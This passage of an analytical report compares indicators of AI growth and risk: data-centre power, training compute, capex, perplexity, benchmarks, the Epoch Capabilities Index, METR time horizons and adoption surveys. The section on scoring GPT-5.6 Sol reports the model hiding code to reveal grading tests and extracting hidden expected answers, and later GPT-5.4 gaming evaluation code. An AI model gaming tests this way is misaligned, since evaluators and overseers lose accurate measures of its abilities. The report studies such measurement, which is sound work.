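If the researchers know which chips a site contains, they estimate its power more reliably by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip, and then by 1.14 to cover other equipment in the computing halls. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) relies on a filing the company made to sell shares, which gives about 210 megawatts of "compute power" for the first group of chips at Colossus 2. Epoch AI interprets this as server power and multiplies it by 1.14 to get the 239 megawatts it lists for October 2025. A second group of chips raised the server power to 430 megawatts and the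 site estimate to 490 in April 2026. At least 400 megawatts of additional server power raised those figures to 830 and 946 in June. The visible cooling equipment alone suggested about 850 megawatts.

According to Epoch AI, about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2, that means a range of 676 to 1,324 megawatts. New Carlisle's lead of about 10% is well within this error, so the ranking of the two sites deserves little weight. The fourfold growth of Colossus 2 in eight months is far larger than the error.

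Data-centre power scores poorly on statistical adequacy under the 1967 rules. It gets no points for its reporting system because its sources are indirect, none for covering whole months because a satellite image shows a single day, and none for length because its record is shorter than five years. It gets only 5 points for coverage, because Epoch AI estimates that its database includes 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. It gets full marks for publishing its error and describing its method (15) and for having no breaks (6). Its total of 26 is lower than that of any of the 120 series in Moore and Shiskin's table of scores, although none of those series came with a measure of total error.

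It does better on the criteria that AI adds. A sceptic and a pessimist would probably record similar values, though both would need some training. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, points out that the published method does not explain in detail how to read the images. Epoch AI itself once estimated an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, given the building's size, because it had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. But a mistake of this kind does not depend on anyone's view of AI risk, and another engineer can find it.

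The two sides would still need to agree on exactly what to count, because different figures for the same site could each be right by their own definitions. Cleanview, a commercial tracker, gives Colossus 2 a capacity of 1,563 megawatts. This is close to the 1,531 megawatts that Epoch AI projects for the finished site, so Cleanview may be counting planned capacity or including the cooling.

The rule is public but not entirely fixed, because Epoch AI improves its models as it learns. Late in November 2026, its website listed Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts, 300 more than in the ranking at the start of the month. An increase like that could be real growth from new equipment or just a revised estimate. The total, 15.7 gigawatts across 99 sites, is also hard to interpret because it depends on coverage. If coverage rose from 30% to 46% while nobody built anything, the total would rise by about half.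 Following a fixed group of sites would avoid the coverage problem, as would following the largest site, which is difficult to miss. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Colossus 2 shows why a publisher's stake in the figures matters. In January 2026 Musk announced that the site had reached one gigawatt, but Epoch AI's satellite analysis found only 350 megawatts of cooling (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*). Epoch AI sells research and advice but doesn't own the data centres, and it has no obvious reason to prefer a high figure to a low one. It still depends on owners for some of its best data. A company has more reason to be careful in a share filing than in a social media post, since investors can sue over false statements, but the filing is still the company's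 own account.

The measure has no built-in ceiling. If construction stops because the grid can't supply more power or investors lose interest, the flat line will reflect a real halt in growth.

Companies could game a data centre series, but doing so would be expensive. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that large cooling equipment is hard to hide. Amazon's standard buildings, however, have no obvious fans outside and can still house tens of thousands of AI chips. New rules could also change the incentives. If a government required a licence for sites above 100 megawatts, a company could build two 95-megawatt sites instead. Epoch AI normally treats buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre if they have the same owner or operator, so the company could put the sites 15 kilometres apart to have them counted separately.

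The series may not last another five years, since it began only in November 2025 and satellite images cost money. However, its open licence would let another organisation continue it from the existing data.

Data-centre power meets nearly every criterion better than the share of test runs in which evaluators judge that an AI model deceived someone. Evaluators may disagree about whether a false answer was a lie or a mistake, and the result depends on which situations they choose. A developer that publishes the figure has a stake in it, and training on similar situations could lower the rate without making the model honest elsewhere. But if the judgements are sound, a rise in deception from 2% to 20% is stronger evidence of danger than any increase in data-centre power.

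### When the criteria conflict

An analyst can sometimes quantify a conflict between criteria before deciding which series to use. Between 1945 and 1961, the hiring rate in American factories typically turned four months before a broader series on job placements, but it was much noisier. Moore and Shiskin calculated that averaging the hiring rate over three months would make the two series about equally smooth. Averaging would shorten the lead by a month, and the hiring rate's later publication would shorten it by another, leaving two months.

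Independence can conflict with accuracy. The owner's chip count is more precise than an estimate based on rooftop fans, but the owner has a stake in the result. Publishing both is a reasonable solution, because a large gap between them is informative. A fixed rule can also conflict with good coverage. If other companies adopt buildings like Amazon's, a rule that counts visible cooling units will miss more and more capacity, but changing the rule will create a break in the series.

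The conflict between neutrality and relevance is much harder to resolve, and taking an average hides it. One neutral series would be the height in metres of the world's tallest data centre. People on opposing sides would record the same value, the rule is simple, hardly anyone has a stake in it, and its value is not close to a maximum. If this series scored 95 on each of the six added criteria and zero for relevance to risk, its equally weighted average would be 81. That is higher than the final score for durable-goods orders, even though the series would be useless as a risk indicator.

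Minimum scores work better than an average for choosing a series. Moore and Shiskin would give little weight to any indicator without economic significance, however good its record. Mushkani similarly recommends that buyers of AI systems set a minimum for each part of the index as well as for the total. A series on AI risk should meet minimums for both neutrality and relevance before anyone compares its other merits.

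The two sides disagree about which series are relevant to AI risk, but they can make more progress by judging relevance to a narrower question. Power capacity is close to a direct measurement of the construction boom, so both sides should accept it in a dispute about whether the boom will last. It provides very little evidence about whether AI systems will escape human control. The measures that would provide more, such as the rate of judged deception, are the ones the two sides are least likely to record the same way.

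## Indicators of AI progress

Data-centre power is a very indirect indicator of what AI systems can do. More direct indicators include the computation and money used to develop a model, and its test scores.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually given in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The company training the model can read the figure from its own logs, but outsiders have to estimate it. Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. The total is 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

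Epoch AI estimated that Grok-2, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, took 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It based this figure on the training time, the available hardware and statements by the company and Musk, and labels it high-precision. Its figures for models with fewer published details are much weaker. It inferred the training compute of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from the model's benchmark scores, and judged that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had probably passed 10^25 FLOP partly because it performed better than GPT-4.5. These are sensible guesses, but they can't be used to test whether compute tracks capability, because they rely on the assumption that it does.

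Companies also disclose too little about training compute to keep the series going. In discussing its capability index, Epoch AI noted that compute data were much more limited for closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, especially recent ones. Public estimates for the leading closed models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, are hard to find. Epoch AI has projected that about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, but it can count only models whose compute it can estimate. If companies disclose less, the count could level off even as they train more large models.

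Even a complete record of training compute could mislead. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used roughly 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5, which used less than GPT-4.5. Anyone relying on training compute alone would have concluded that OpenAI was going backwards, although GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5. Capabilities can improve without more training compute because developers can find more efficient training methods, and because "reasoning" models do much of their computation when they answer a question.

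The final training run is also a small part of the research effort. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went into the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. The estimate is uncertain and covers one company in one year, and companies rarely publish the split. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research computation only when they were preparing to go public.

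A company's total computing capacity is easier to track than the compute used for each model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. However, OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve customers, up from a smaller share in 2024, so its research compute grew more slowly than the total.

### Capital spending

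Capital spending, or capex, is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment. Listed companies publish it in their accounts, so people who disagree about AI will still record the same figure. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capex by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI puts AI capex across the industry at close to $1 trillion a year.

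Estimating how much of a company's capex goes to AI takes more judgement than reading total capex from its accounts. Amazon's capex includes warehouses, for example, and a data centre may run both AI models and ordinary websites. Capex also rises when chips become more expensive, even if companies buy no more of them. If a company rents a data centre instead of building one, some or all of the spending may appear in the landlord's accounts.

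Epoch AI also thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to the most advanced ("frontier") models. The link between capex and frontier progress therefore depends on how companies divide their chips. If total compute doubles while the frontier developers' share falls from 40% to 25%, their compute rises by only 25% (2 × 25 ÷ 40 = 1.25).

Capital expenditure is still a good measure of how much money companies are committing to AI. But executives base this spending on what they expect AI to earn, and they could be wrong about that for several years before the spending data reflect it.

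### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure that lies between inputs and outputs. OpenAI published its own figures. The blogger thezvi supports the idea in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but describes two problems with it.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

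Average loss per token and perplexity are hard to compare across models because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 2,600. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,000, their average losses are 2.0 and 2.6, and their perplexities are 7.4 and 13.5. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, but the result would still depend on the choice of passage, because a model does better on text that resembles its training data.

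Perplexity also misses whatever a model learns after pretraining. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar values although almost three years separate them. In thezvi's reading, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models. A regulator who relied on perplexity would have seen very little of that progress. The values have improved quickly again since GPT-5.3.

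### Single benchmarks

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems published by Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best AI model solved about 5% of them. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), in September 2026, fourteen months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

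The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has 43 problems, down from 50 in the original, and the revision dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections probably explain little of such a large rise, but they mean the two scores are not strictly comparable.

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and Sarma and colleagues say that leading ones often do so within two years. A saturated benchmark can still show that models have reached a certain level, but tracking further progress requires a new series.

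Faulty questions can make a benchmark useless before scores reach 100%. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix 500 real software problems, and automated tests check their solutions. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem might score only about 84%.

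The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembers the expected solution can pass a faulty test that an equally good programmer who hasn't seen it would fail. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory. OpenAI audited only problems that models often failed, so it would have missed many tests that accept wrong solutions.

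A model's benchmark score also depends on its harness, the software that passes information to the model, carries out its actions and manages what it remembers. In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

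Both figures can be correct. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing companies, because every model gets the same harness. The higher figure is more relevant to someone who wants to know what people can do with GPT-6 Astra, since users can choose the better harness. But if a series used the standard harness one month and OpenAI's the next, it would show a 37-point jump without any change in the model.

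Companies also choose when to publish their scores, and usually do so when they release a model. Mogensen and Stockton report in *Beyond benchmarks* that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing organisation METR, suggests companies instead publish their highest internal score on a fixed schedule. With updates every three months, for example, a company could not keep a large advance out of the published scores just by delaying a release.

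### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks so the series can continue after any one of them saturates. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks. A simple average would not work, because models take different tests and 50% on a hard test is better than 50% on an easy one.

Epoch AI uses a method that educational researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark with the formula

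score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%.

Epoch AI estimates C, D and α together because none of them is known in advance. Suppose model A scores 60% on an old test and 2% on a new one, while model B scores 98% and 55%. The values that fit all four scores make B more capable than A and the new test harder than the old one. Epoch AI can then place a third model on the same scale even if it takes only the new test. In practice, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end are weak evidence of capability. The calculation leaves out release dates and training compute, so the index has no built-in upward trend.

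The benchmark scores determine only relative positions. Adding 10 to every C and D would not change the predictions, nor would doubling every C and D and halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

In September 2026, Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra gave the model an ECI of 167, 17 points above GPT-5. If a model scores 50% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a 17-point gain would raise its expected score to about 80%. On ARC-AGI, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3 with a slope of 0.21, the same gain would raise the expected score from 50% to about 97%. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra (discussed in thezvi, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*), so 167 is not the score of its newest model.

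Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the index has no maximum, which is true of the formula, but the index still needs a supply of hard benchmarks. If new models score above 90% on nearly every benchmark, fewer of them will have the four informative scores that Epoch AI requires.

Scores also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows how much by recalculating models' scores using only benchmarks from one field, such as mathematics or software. A model that excels in one field can have a modest general score, and someone worried about cyberattacks may care much more about the relevant field than about the average.

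Lewis (2026) makes the more basic objection in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each point represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. He argues that we need such a scale to say that progress is speeding up. Equal steps on the ECI have equal effects in its logistic formula, but Epoch AI chose that formula. A different curve could rank the models in the same order but stretch the upper part of the scale, making a steady rise look like an acceleration. The sceptic and the pessimist can therefore use the ECI to agree on which of two models did better overall, but it is weaker evidence about whether progress is accelerating.

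### METR's time horizon

METR measures capability in working time, which is easier to understand than index points. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it gets the figure. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

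p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model should complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

This is the same type of curve as the one behind the ECI, with ln h as the model's capability and ln t as the task's difficulty. The main difference is that Epoch AI infers difficulty from AI models' scores, whereas METR uses the time people need to complete the task. This gives the time horizon a natural unit, but it assumes that tasks get harder for AI at a steady rate as they get longer for people.

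Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

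A two-hour horizon does not mean that an AI model can do any two hours of a professional's job. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have clear criteria for success, and the people it times are new to them. An employee who knows the project would often be faster. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates from company data that AI models reach 80% success only on real tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the success rate at the company on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026.

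METR also has few tasks long enough to test the newest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its current set, Time Horizon 1.1, take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those, relying on estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). When it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its list at that time had no time horizon for several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. METR acknowledged the difficulty in the title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

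### Scoring GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended mostly on how METR scored cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

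METR normally counts attempts in which the model cheats as failures, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting those attempts as successes raises the horizon to over 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, but it also removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The confidence interval then runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

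270 hours is about 24 times 11.3 hours, or 4.6 doublings (2^4.6 ≈ 24). At one doubling every four months, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as about 18 months of progress.

The standard rule counts cheating as failure, so the horizon depends on whether the model can do a task and whether it does so honestly. The horizon may therefore understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it properly. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model gets a passing grade by any means. A pessimist could argue that finding and exploiting weaknesses is itself a dangerous ability, while a sceptic could reply that copying a hidden answer is no evidence that the model can do a week's work.

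METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. OpenAI supplied some of those results and had to approve the publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Choosing a start date

METR's doubling time depends heavily on where the trend starts. The table shows the doubling times for Time Horizon 1.1 and the horizon each trend would reach two years after Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes.

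| Start of trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17.4 times | 1,610 hours |

At 40 hours a week, the forecasts range from less than two weeks of work to about 40 weeks. METR published these doubling times in January 2026 and corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March, so the exact values have changed. The start date affects the forecasts much more than a small correction to the horizons does.

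Choosing a start date requires a view of what causes progress. Someone who thinks reasoning models began a lasting period of faster growth will prefer 2024, while someone who thinks the boost is temporary will give more weight to the longer record. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the same data, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, will by then take up a sizeable share of spending on computation.

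Fithian's result is another possible explanation for some of the recent rapid growth in time horizons. METR estimates that GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had one of 60 minutes. Between these two models, horizons passed through the range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, so they could grow quickly without an equally large gain in ability.

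The starting point also matters for claims that progress has recently accelerated. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's 2026 examination of internal data at Anthropic. On Anthropic's capability index, progress after October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

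That estimate also included unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the internal models rule out a reading that the public models alone would allow, in which there was one sudden jump and otherwise no change in pace. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk.

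### The case for a consistent rule

One can accept all the criticisms of individual values in these series and still trust the trend. If METR overestimates the length of every task by 50%, every value is too high by the same factor, so the doubling time is still right. The same argument supports always counting cheating as failure, even if people disagree about whether that is the best rule.

The size of the changes supports this defence. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew about 90-fold, or 6.5 doublings. An error of 20% in one of the two values changes that total by only about a quarter of a doubling. When METR introduced its new tasks, its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, although METR's reuse of the old values for the three earliest models weakens this evidence. The doubling time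 since 2023, for which METR had new estimates throughout, fell from 165 to 131 days, but both the old and new estimates show very rapid growth.

Even under a consistent rule, k changes if the models' behaviour changes. If newer models cheat more often, counting cheating as failure will hide more and more of what they might have been able to do. Counting it as success would make the series rise as models got better at exploiting the tests. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an article labelled as AI-generated, gives GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if exploits count as successes. If those figures are right, the ratio of the second horizon to the first rose from about 2.3 for GPT-5.4 to at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

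METR can keep its standard rule for scoring cheating and publish the result under the other rule beside it, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the two results are close, sceptics and pessimists can use the same time horizon without first agreeing about cheating. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are too far apart for that. The choice of rule affects how the model ranks, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* places it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the standard rule.

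## Indicators of AI adoption, in the economy and inside AI companies

Even a model that tops every capability ranking may change very little if hardly anyone uses it. Use is hard to measure, even with surveys. Late in 2025, American surveys of AI use at work produced figures of 18%, 41% and 78%, and each may be correct.

### How many firms use AI?

Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared the three surveys for the Federal Reserve. The 18% comes from firms in the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the 41% from individuals in the Real-Time Population Survey, and the 78% from senior executives in the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty. The table also includes a figure from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper that weights firms in the Census result by number of employees, and one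 from the OECD (2026), which publishes the share of firms using AI for member countries that have data.

| Survey | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Census Bureau | US firms that use AI | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | US workers whose firm uses AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | US workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, language models only | US workers whose firm uses them | 54% |
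| Survey of Business Uncertainty, any AI | US workers whose firm uses AI | 78% |
| OECD, 2025 | Firms with at least ten employees, outside finance | 20.2% |

Weighting matters because firms differ so much in size. In Allen's figures, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but provide 27% of employment, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% and provide 56%. Suppose an economy has 100 one-person firms and one 100-person firm. If 20 employees of the large firm use AI and nobody else does, about 1% of firms use AI, 50% of workers have an employer that uses it, and 10% of workers use it themselves.

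Allen thinks differences in sampling and weighting probably explain most of the variation between the surveys, but the working paper's result suggests that they explain less. Weighting by employment raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%, which accounts for 14 of the 60 points between the Census firms and the Atlanta executives. Most of the other 46 points must come from how the surveys word their questions, who answers, and who agrees to take part.

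Allen suggests several such causes. The Census Bureau originally worded its question to capture substantial use of AI, and firms may still read it that way. About one in ten Census respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses AI. Executives are probably better informed, but they may also feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, there may instead have been pressure to hide AI use, because companies were worried about security and employees had reason to keep quiet. If so, reported use has grown partly because people have become more willing to report it.

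Non-response could also distort the Census figure. The bureau gets about 20,000 answers from each group of 200,000 firms, enough to keep random sampling error to about half a percentage point, but the firms that reply may differ from those that don't. If firms using AI were twice as likely to reply, and the bureau's adjustments did nothing to correct for it, a true rate of 10% would appear as 18% (20 ÷ 110). Even under this extreme assumption, the series would rise and fall with actual use as long as the imbalance stayed the same.

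The OECD's 20.2% and the American 18% describe different populations of firms. The OECD leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, which raises its average, whereas 57% of American firms have fewer than five. It also leaves out financial services, where AI use is high, which lowers the average. The closeness of the two figures is therefore weak evidence of whether American firms are ahead or behind. In the OECD's comparison of countries, the latest values for Canada, Japan and Switzerland are from 2023, which makes them old for a technology spreading this quickly.

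The OECD's data on AI adoption can be read as showing that growth is slowing or that it is speeding up slightly. The share of firms using AI was 8.7% in 2023, 14.2% in 2024 and 20.2% in 2025. The relative increase fell from 63% to 42%, which the OECD describes as a moderation, but the increase in percentage points rose from 5.5 to 6.0. Relative growth must eventually slow in any series that cannot exceed 100%, so the slowdown is weak evidence that firms are losing interest.

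Survey results can depend more on who takes part than on anything else. Inc. Arabia reports that 61% of small and medium-sized firms in another OECD survey used at least one AI application. In the OECD's regular statistics, 17% of small firms and 30% of medium-sized ones used AI. The 2,018 firms in the survey with the higher figure answered through online platforms, and its organisers warn that such firms are more digitally advanced than most. Similar caution applies to the consultancy McKinsey's widely quoted yearly survey, which also relies on people who choose to answer an online questionnaire, many of them at very large companies.

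The Census series is the best of these for a claim about the share of American firms that use AI, and Allen reaches the same conclusion. Its one serious defect is that the bureau changed the question.

### The break in the Census series

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully answer no. The bureau then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", so the same furniture maker would now answer yes.

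According to EIG, an American think tank, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, as measured by the old survey question. Under the new question, it was 17.3% in November. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a share of 19.8% in early May 2026, and by July it had reached 22%.

On the new question alone, AI use rose from about 18% at the end of 2025 to 22%, an increase of roughly a fifth. Joining the two series would make it look as if use had more than doubled in ten months, from 10% to 22%.

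We can estimate July's figure on the old definition by chaining the two series. If 18% on the new question corresponds to 10% on the old one, then 22% corresponds to 22 × 10 ÷ 18, or about 12%. This assumes that the ratio between the two questions stayed constant and that use did not grow between the last old figure and the first new ones. But according to Allen, the old series had been rising by 3.9 points a year, so it might have reached 11% by December, which would make the July estimate about 13%.

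The ratio probably has not stayed exactly constant, because it differed widely between industries. Allen finds that the new wording raised reported use by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. An accountant who uses AI probably uses it for the service she sells, while a factory may use it only in the office. If the four points of growth since December came entirely from firms like the manufacturers, they would equal 4 ÷ 2.59, or 1.5 points, on the old question. If they came from firms like those in professional services, they would equal 4 ÷ 1.47, or 2.7 points. Starting from 10%, the old series would now be between 11.5% and 12.7%.

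The estimate of the level is therefore fairly robust, but the estimate of the growth rate isn't. A gain of 1.5 to 2.7 points over seven months is equivalent to 2.6 to 4.7 points a year, and the old series had been growing by 3.9 points a year. These figures therefore can't show whether adoption has slowed or sped up since the question changed. The bureau could have avoided the problem by asking half its sample the old question for a few more months, which would have measured the ratio directly in each industry.

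The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, and so far their answers have been accurate. Around the turn of the year, the answers implied that use would reach 22%, which is what the bureau found in July. Allen reports a similar match for the first half of 2025. Two matches are a short record, but this leading indicator doesn't depend on a theory of AI, and anyone can check it twice a year.

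### Hours, users and revenue

A firm counts as a user whether it asked a chatbot one question in the past two weeks or rebuilt its business around AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57% of firms using AI use it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Census Bureau lists. In late 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI at work, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. In the Atlanta survey, 35% of respondents used AI for up to an hour a week and 29% for one to five hours. Daily use and hours will become more informative as the yes-or-no figures approach their maximum.

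AI companies have more detailed records than any survey, but the user counts they publish can be hard to interpret. A company counts accounts that were active in some period, so someone with separate home and work accounts counts twice, and someone who tries a chatbot once counts the same as someone who uses it all day. A monthly count will also be higher than a weekly count of the same product. People who reach a model through another company's software may not be counted at all.

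Revenue is better evidence that customers find AI useful, because they have to pay for it. But revenue depends on price as well as use. If the price per token halves while customers use twice as many tokens, revenue stays flat. Allen considers the lack of data on token prices and quantities an important gap, and points out that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the investment in AI. Revenue could therefore grow very quickly while most firms still use AI for an hour a week.

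Adding up the revenue of several AI companies can count the same money twice. Suppose a developer sells $60 of model use to a start-up, and the start-up charges a customer $100 for a coding assistant that runs on the model. Their combined revenue is $160, but the customer has paid only $100.

Young companies often announce "annualised" revenue, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If a company earns $1 billion in January and grows by 10% a month, it earns about $2.9 billion in December. Its annualised revenue is then $34 billion, although it has earned only $21 billion during the year. Both figures are correct, but comparing one company's annualised revenue with another's annual revenue can rank them wrongly.

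Outside auditors check the annual accounts of listed companies, but they do not normally check user counts or annualised revenue. Private American companies generally do not have to publish their accounts. For a company such as Google or Microsoft, the audited revenue total includes advertising or office software, and management decides what counts as "AI revenue" when it announces a separate figure. A sceptic and a pessimist can both rely on the audited total, but it does not show how much of the revenue comes from AI.

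### How much code does AI write?

Use of AI inside AI companies also matters because, if AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, progress could speed itself up and people could lose track of how the systems work. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two views of the growing use of AI in research. Some observers see it as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see an ordinary extension of the software tools that programmers have always used.

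Companies most readily publish the share of their code that AI writes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement by Google's parent company that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

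These figures don't show that Anthropic has automated more of its work than Google, because Google's figure is several months older and "new code" may include drafts that nobody merges. Each company also needs a rule for mixed authorship. If a programmer accepts ten lines from an AI system and rewrites four of them, a company could credit the AI system with ten lines, six or none. An engineer could raise the reported share by choosing a more generous rule, without changing how anyone works.

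A high share of AI-written code doesn't show that people write less code. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. The true share is above 80%, so the human part may be smaller. At a share of about 87.5%, engineers would be writing as much code as in 2024, and AI systems would be adding seven times that amount.

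### Does more code mean more research?

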